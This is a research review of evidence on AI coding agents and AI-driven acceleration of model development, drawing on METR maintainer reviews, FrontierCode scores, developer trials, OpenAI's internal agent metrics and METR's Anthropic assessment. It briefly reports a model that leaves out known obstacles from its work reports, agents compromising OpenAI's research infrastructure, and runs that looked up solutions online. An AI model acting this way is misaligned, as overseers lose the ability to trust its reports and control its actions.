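METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, and a 34% rate as 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across all the issues, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these issues fell from about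 50 minutes to about 8, although both figures are rough because the issues cover a narrow range of lengths.

Some of the rejections were for poor style. In others, the change did not fix the reported problem or it broke something else, so part of the gap came from weak tests. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a test written for one change may reject other valid solutions, but METR found this in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

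The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing. But the comparison was also lenient, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

These rejection rates are now out of date. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and companies have released several generations since. Code quality was already improving across the models in the study, and it accounted for most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. But when METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year and could easily have been zero.

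### Writing maintainers' standards into the grader

A better grader could measure some of what unit tests miss. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes an attempt to build one by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers prepared 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They wrote down what would make them refuse a change, and a solution that fails any of these blocking criteria scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which weighted criteria it meets. Programs check what they can, for example by running the tests the agent wrote on the unrepaired code, where those tests should fail. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

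In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is currently the same either way, so no test of it could have caught the problem. But such a function also lets a maintainer change how warnings work in a single place. If somebody later changed it to send warnings to a file, only the first line of this warning would go there. The model had followed the instruction but missed this part of its purpose, which the maintainer had made a blocking criterion.

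In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best FrontierCode score, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1. The versions differ somewhat, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes, for instance, that this version gives zero to runs in which the model looked up a solution online.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then raised the standard again, with larger tasks from more projects and stricter criteria.

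| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Failed attempts score zero and the others score at most one, so a score of 45.5% means Opus 5.5 cleared every blocking criterion in at least 45.5% of its attempts. That is far better than what METR's reviewers saw in 2025, and the work was much harder.

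The six models scored within 8 points of each other on the old version, but their scores spanned 22 points on the new one. SWE-2 dropped from third place to last. Some developers may have trained their models on tasks that closely resembled the old ones, so less of the skill carried over to the new version. Harder tasks can also reveal differences between models that an easier test misses, and the scores alone don't show which happened.

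### Trials that timed developers

Mergeable code from an agent is useful to a developer only if getting it takes less time than writing it. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The finding attracted attention because models at the time did well on benchmarks. METR suspected that this was partly because code can pass tests without being mergeable. The trial ended in June 2025, and few developers would now choose the tools it tested.

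METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The ten developers from the first trial finished 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done that way. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on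 something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

For these reasons, METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. Developers' reluctance to work without AI also suggests a larger speed-up, but we can't use it to estimate the size, because developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed.

### Twice as many changes at one company

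Using company records avoids the problem of recruiting volunteers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company and 196,212 of their pull requests. This is a different team from the He and colleagues who ran the experiments on training environments. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

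Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many. They don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. AI may not have caused all the increase. He and colleagues estimated a 1.46-fold gain when they compared developers with their coworkers in the same month to remove changes that affected everyone. Even that estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

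The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise, and developers were not especially likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But reverts are a crude measure. A badly structured change can work for years while making every later change harder, and He and colleagues had no data on defects that reached customers.

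The company had also changed how it reviewed code. Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. By the end, people reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI tools reviewed 84%, up from 19%. The company clearly ran short of human review capacity. It's harder to say how much this mattered, because the code may have needed less scrutiny, or nobody may have looked closely enough to find the problems.

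The results for older code offer a little more evidence about judgement. After developers adopted AI, their output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. AI may have helped less with older code because such code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, which would be difficult for an agent to infer. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

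### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the process from writing code to releasing it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Commits, the batches of changes that developers record as they work, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone.

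The gains shrank at each later stage. Developers who used all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, and estimate that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. But their model assumes that people still handle the final stages, so it can't explain why they do. Agents may lack the judgement to decide what is ready, reviewers may be short of time, or a project may have no reason to release more often. A release might also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss.

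Demand could also be part of the explanation. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of the new apps had hardly any users. Either many of them were poor or people had not discovered them yet, and the researchers could not tell which from the data.

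The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves. An AI training script does not have to attract customers in an app store, and its only users may be the team that wrote it. The 30% figure is therefore a weak guide to how much faster coding could speed up research inside an AI company, although people there may still need to check the work.

### A lasting limit or a lag

In its 2025 update, METR considered the possibility that agents were improving at documentation, structure and other hard-to-score qualities about as fast as at the core logic, but from a lower starting point. Much of the later evidence fits this. Code quality improved between successive Claude models, and scores on the first versions of FrontierCode rose quickly within a few months. If a language model can judge these qualities well enough, developers can also train agents on them. The qualities might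 matter less if agents take over maintaining the code, though METR thinks this somewhat unlikely, since clear structure and documentation become more useful as a project grows.

Cognition still reports that models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. The company has a commercial interest in promoting its benchmark, but it also sells a coding agent, so it has little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

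A lag is the better explanation for anything that a maintainer can write down as a criterion. But writing the criteria is expensive. METR paid $150 an hour in its first trial, and at that rate 40 hours of a maintainer's time costs $6,000, three times the top of the usual price range for a training task. If companies have to pay for this in every new kind of work, agents could keep improving at software as the grading-limit hypothesis predicts.

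The warning function also shows a limit of such criteria. The maintainer could write a rule about it because he could already imagine how the code might change, but people can't write rules for consequences they haven't foreseen. A team may discover a bad design decision only a year later, when a simple change takes a week. None of these studies followed AI-written code long enough to measure such delayed effects.

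## What AI agents do in research at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how its agents do on the everyday work its own researchers give them, which, unlike benchmark and contest tasks, was not prepared as a test. It published accounts of this on September 6 and November 18, 2026.

### The claim to have built a research intern

OpenAI based its September announcement of a research intern on its own measurements. An intern should be able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But the success rates OpenAI highlighted in November only cover tasks of up to four to eight hours, so they don't directly test that part of the claim.

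In the six months before the September report, a person also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. This fits the definition, since an intern works under direction, but a system that needs help this often could not run a research programme on its own.

Researchers seem to find the agents useful. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where colleagues could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also became less frequent. Researchers could still have asked a colleague, but more of them apparently chose to ask an agent. However, this evidence is about troubleshooting, where researchers can usually tell whether the advice worked.

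### How OpenAI measured success

The tasks came from ordinary sessions in which OpenAI's research staff used coding agents. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person, whereas METR pays people to do many of its tasks and times them.

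OpenAI excluded cases from its September figures when the classifier could not determine what had happened. If 30 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 40 were unclear, for example, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. OpenAI also dropped any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes more of the work that needs research judgement than of other work. After an agent repairs a crashed training job, the job either runs or it doesn't, but when an agent recommends one experiment over another, the records may not show whether the advice was good.

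The classifier can also be wrong about the cases it judges. It could accept a plausible analysis that a specialist would reject, much as the weak rubric graders did in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. OpenAI acknowledges that such measures are complex to develop and validate.

OpenAI changed its method for November and reported the share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention, so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable. Requiring no intervention is a strict standard, and people may intervene for reasons other than a mistake by the agent. Lee points out that goals can change during a project, and a researcher who changes her mind halfway through has to tell the agent.

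### Which tasks agents complete

On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate without intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate on the shorter tasks.

Better models may not explain the whole increase in the success rate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. If researchers learned which requests tend to fail and stopped making them, the rate would have risen even with the same model.

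OpenAI also broke down the results for August 1 to October 18 by type of work. The table adds figures from two news accounts of the report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success without intervention |
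| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Some rows, such as communication and analysis, are broad categories, and others are single kinds of task. The task types may also differ in length. If monitoring tasks tend to be short, that would partly explain their high success rate.

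In OpenAI's figures, agents do better at analysis than at any kind of building, which is the opposite of what the grading-limit hypothesis predicts.

One explanation is that skill has transferred to work that is hard to grade. Another is that failures are easier to see in code, because a crash in a serving program is obvious, while an analysis with a subtle error can look finished. TechRadar reports that work that seemed complete sometimes contained mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the pattern, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

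The 29% for building environments is consistent with Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 guess that models were about three years away from making their own practice environments.

### Who supplied the ideas

OpenAI asked staff where the main ideas behind two of its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, came from. Researchers in post-training (the stages after pretraining, including RL) and in safety credited people with all of them, according to iXBT, although models had helped carry them out. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Codex made this contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model. Interviewees credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

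Agents contributed ideas in pretraining, the area with the clearest score. A pretraining team can test a proposal by training a small model and measuring its loss, whereas a safety team often has no comparable number. This fits the grading-limit hypothesis, but a few interviews are weak evidence. Pretraining researchers might instead have used agents more, or been more willing to give them credit.

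Staff still think they are better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They also complained about "AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated work. One pretraining researcher believed he was better at telling which ideas deserved attention but had no confidence that this would last.

The usage data also support this. In September OpenAI sorted the text its agents had written by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category had grown since January, notably technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the text. That alone does not show that people make nearly all the plans, because a decision about what to study next may take a paragraph, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

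### More agents, running for longer

The amount of work given to agents has grown much faster than their success rates. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October it used 5.7 per researcher per day, eleven times an earlier level of 0.5. At the busiest point of a typical day, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running, and over a tenth had at least 16.

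*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the August figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. But an agent-workday measures running time, not output. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total, but one that succeeds may do in one hour what takes a person several.

The median researcher's daily use rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, and daily use at the 90th percentile rose from about $7,000 to $23,000. These figures are based on the list prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and some of the rise could come from a switch to more expensive models.

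OpenAI also asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. But nobody had to make the trade, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

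Researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown as well. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures, because the work that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

### When one task depends on another

A research project is made up of many tasks, and a mistake in an early one can ruin the rest. Suppose that a project has five steps, that all of them must succeed, and that success at one step has no effect on the chances at another. If each step succeeds 79% of the time, like monitoring a training run, the whole project succeeds with probability

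0.79⁵ ≈ 0.31

If each step succeeds 35% of the time, like launching a run, the result is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%.

A more realistic project would mix different kinds of work, such as building an environment (29%), launching a training run (35%), monitoring it (79%), analysing the results (58%) and reporting them (69%). Multiplying these success rates gives about a 3% chance of completing all five steps. To finish half of its five-step projects, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 87% of the time.

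Real projects differ somewhat because people and agents can catch errors and try again. Suppose an agent gets up to three independent attempts at each step, and someone can always tell whether an attempt has worked. A 35% success rate per attempt then becomes 73% per step, and the five-step project succeeds about 20% of the time. With a 79% rate per attempt, it succeeds about 95% of the time.

These figures are too optimistic, because repeated attempts are not independent. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and further attempts would not have helped. Retrying also requires someone to notice that a step has failed, which is easy when a training job crashes but difficult when an analysis rests on a bad comparison. An undetected error could affect every later step while the agent appears to be making good progress.

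The agent's own reports may not reveal the problem either. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's risk framework. Stronger models should fail at fewer steps, but if their reports are less complete, the remaining failures will be harder to find.

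### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam uses these records to argue against the benchmark extrapolations. He estimates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

Naam adjusted the OpenAI estimate upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. For Google, he relied on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. This chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether Google's agents were improving. Naam mentions no adjustment to the nine-minute figure, so the difference between the two companies may not mean much.

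To compare these figures with the benchmark trend, Naam needed time horizons for current models. METR has not published reliable ones, because its tasks are too short. He used a rule of thumb that others had noticed among the models METR did test, that the 80% horizon doubles for about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

80% horizon = *h*₀ × 2^((ECI − ECI₀)/5)

Here *h*₀ and ECI₀ are the horizon and score of a model that METR has measured. The horizon should double with every five-point increase in score. Naam calculated that the converted horizon was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours.

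The rule fits the recent trend well. Epoch AI measures growth of about 14 ECI points a year, which under the rule would double the horizon every 130 days, and METR estimates 131 days for 50% horizons. But the rule comes from older models and METR's tidy tasks, and nobody has tested whether it holds for models beyond METR's range. If it doesn't, some of the gap comes from the conversion rather than from weakness in the agents.

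Naam's more important finding is that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted, so the gap is widening. If agents were improving at METR's pace, they would close the 33-fold gap in less than two years, since it amounts to about five doublings.

### How much of the gap is real

Much of the 33-fold difference could arise because METR's testers are new to each project. Naam accepts that an expert could be up to ten times faster. Dividing 33 by the ratios of 5 to 18 that METR found on its own software leaves a gap of about two- to sevenfold.

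A constant difference of this kind would not affect growth, though, so the slow growth needs another explanation.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that the choice of an 80% threshold matters a great deal here. METR's curve relates success to task length, and it is possible to draw one through the two success rates for March and another through the two for October. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two bands gives these rough results:

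| | March | October | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. So the agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, especially as he adjusted his figure. But the calculation shows that the same agents can seem to improve quickly by one measure and hardly at all by another. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend.

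Both figures are still below what the ECI rule predicts. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on the company's own version of the index. At that rate, the rule predicts that the horizon would become nearly four times as long in seven months.

The slow growth at 80% could mean that agents remain unreliable even on short tasks. In that case, longer horizons at 50% would do little to reduce how much people have to check. Or some short tasks may fail for reasons a better model can't fix, such as a request that makes no sense. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam tried to allow for this and says the uncertainty does not much change his conclusions, but the size of the correction is hard to know from outside the company.

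Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 80% on routine tasks and from 10% to 40% on unusual ones. If the share of routine tasks falls from nine in ten to four in ten, its overall success rate rises only from 55% to 56%. This can happen within a single time band, because an unusual task may take a person no longer than a routine one. OpenAI saw researchers delegate longer and more high-level tasks over the year, so such a shift could have hidden some of the improvement. Researchers could equally have learned to avoid requests that fail, which would have made the improvement look larger.

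Finally, four months is a short time to measure a trend, and these months were unusual. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI introduced restrictions that forced teams to change how they ran training experiments. That may have made some tasks temporarily harder for agents. OpenAI could settle several of these questions by giving each new model the same set of past research tasks and having specialists judge the results. It plans to keep tracking signs of recursive self-improvement but, according to EconoTimes, has set no date for another update.

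## Whether AI has sped up model development at Anthropic

OpenAI measured its agents on individual tasks. Agents could get much better at such tasks without speeding up OpenAI's model development, because other steps in the research might still cause delays. Anthropic has published more direct evidence about the overall pace. It has estimated how much of its research Claude leads, and in autumn 2026 it let METR examine internal data to judge whether Claude models were improving faster than before.

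### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, introduced a prototype index of how far AI has automated the company's own research. Anthropic uses its internal work records, including Slack messages and documents, to divide the work into tasks. Its own models then rate each task on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

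Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February and 26% by August. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when it reaches AL4. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. None was at AL5.

At both levels, the researcher chooses the question, such as whether removing duplicate text helps. At AL3, she might ask Claude to write the filter, check it herself, then ask for the training scripts and put the pieces together. At AL4, she would ask Claude to run the whole comparison, and she would then review its answer.

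Claude may not be a good judge of its own contribution. Agents write some of the messages and documents in the records, and a summary that overstates an agent's part could raise the rating. The records may also omit decisions that researchers made in conversation. Because so much work is rated AL3, a slightly more generous rater could move a large share of it to AL4. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

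OpenAI's agents also improved a good deal in 2026, so the rise in Anthropic's index is probably real, though its size is less certain. Human raters could check the size by rating a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures like these.

The index does not measure speed either. Suppose its percentages were shares of researchers' time, and the 26% of work that Claude leads no longer took people any time. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the team would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude also halved the time people spent on the AL3 work, the team would be about 2.4 times as fast. The same index value is compatible with both speed-ups, and with none if researchers spend the time they save checking Claude's work.

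### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the models this research produced. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

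METR held about 15 interviews and saw data on training compute, headcount, spending on agents, and efficiency gains. It also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment. They finished training between July and October.

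METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's internal capabilities index, have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

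METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely, because improvements in method tend to get harder to find. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at the public models could reasonably have seen a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

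### Why the baseline matters

AECI combines the results of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. It uses item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. This puts models on one scale even if they were run on different benchmarks.

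To look for an acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after it:

acceleration = *b*₂ / *b*₁

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the slopes of the earlier and later lines, in points per year. The ratio can be large because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow.

The scores of 130, 133 and 140 that Kaplan published for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show how much this can matter. Anthropic released these models in June 2024, October 2024 and February 2025. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that scores now rise by 28 points a year:

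| Baseline | Earlier growth, points per year | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June to October 2024 | 9 | 3.1 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | 15 | 1.9 |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | 21 | 1.3 |

METR's baseline is much less erratic because it covers 19 months and more models. But METR says it could be overestimating the acceleration, partly because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

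Some of the 1.9-fold acceleration may come from the shift to reasoning models, a change in training that happened before AI was doing much of the research. Reasoning models improved faster than others in Epoch AI's study of the whole field. Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost a year into METR's baseline period, and all the models in the later period are reasoning models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. If the earlier scores made progress before October 2025 look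 too slow, the real acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

An acceleration of 1.1 times would hardly be noticeable, but it is at the low end of the range, and no published estimate is below 1. Progress on benchmarks has probably sped up, and "about twice" is a reasonable central guess with a wide margin of error.

The figure is a guess about well-specified tasks, though. The acceleration may not extend to messier ones, as Chan and Huamani reported, so the figure could overstate overall progress. It could also understate it, because METR saw signs that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

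### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth, such as tripling compute every year, is already part of the earlier slope, so compute could explain a faster pace only if it had started to grow faster. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fairly little training compute fits this finding.

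METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

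Cotra argues that AI must have sped up researchers much more than it sped up model progress. She attributes progress to more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year, and compute's contribution stays the same, the contribution from methods has to triple to three units for overall progress to double from two units to four.

Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in methods. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold gain, so labour would have to rise four- to ninefold. She raises her estimate to about tenfold because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, though she calls it very uncertain.

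Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that experiment compute probably grew faster than its earlier trend. If Claude lets researchers write ten experiments in the time one used to take, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy or free up the chips to run them. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train the models themselves, but not in the compute used for research.

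Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour and R&D compute both triple, progress triples too. The table shows how much labour would be needed to triple progress in methods, ignoring the growing difficulty of new discoveries. The increases are relative to the earlier trend.

| Increase in R&D compute | Increase in labour needed |
| --- | --- |
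| None | 7.4-fold |
| 2-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 3-fold | 3.0-fold |

If R&D compute rose in step with AI's boost to labour, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute.

Anthropic could probably afford more experiments. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled that quarter. The interviews also offer some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code.

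But Tadepalli has no measurement of the growth in R&D compute and infers it from Anthropic's incentives. The inference depends on Anthropic being able to get more chips at a steady price. Anthropic may instead have to take them from training or from serving customers, which would become more costly the more it took. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. He finds this implausible, but outsiders don't know the real cost. The compute figures Anthropic published in September give the share of R&D compute that went to safety work in one week of July, about 6%, but not how fast the total was growing.

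Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic devoted more chips to experiments because Claude had made experiments easier to set up, one could fairly credit AI with the whole speedup, or divide the credit between AI and the chips, since Claude would have helped less without them. The distinction matters because, if much of the speedup depends on R&D compute, a shortage of chips would slow the acceleration however good the agents became. So would a legal limit on R&D compute, which is the kind of regulation Tadepalli's argument favours.

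METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. This is compatible with Tadepalli's argument, since experiment compute will not hold Anthropic back as long as it can keep adding more. METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its current view.

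### Staff who say they are twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

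Anthropic's earlier surveys had raised similar doubts. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in the company's February risk report. Redwood Research asked, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, what question had produced a previous fourfold figure and how long people had spent answering it.

Staff may also be counting work they would not otherwise have done. A researcher who makes a chart in five minutes instead of an hour has worked 12 times as fast, but if the chart wasn't worth an hour of her time, she has gained less than 55 minutes. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and METR (2026) has modelled how faster coding affects a researcher's total output.

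Cotra says the staff's figure is surprisingly close to her estimate of about ten. The match is less persuasive because her estimate assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If that compute rose as Tadepalli suggests, a labour uplift of three or four might be enough.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

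Reading the full version would not settle everything, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR also collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. They may have been the best-informed people available, but their involvement made the assessment less independent than an audit by people who gathered all the evidence themselves.

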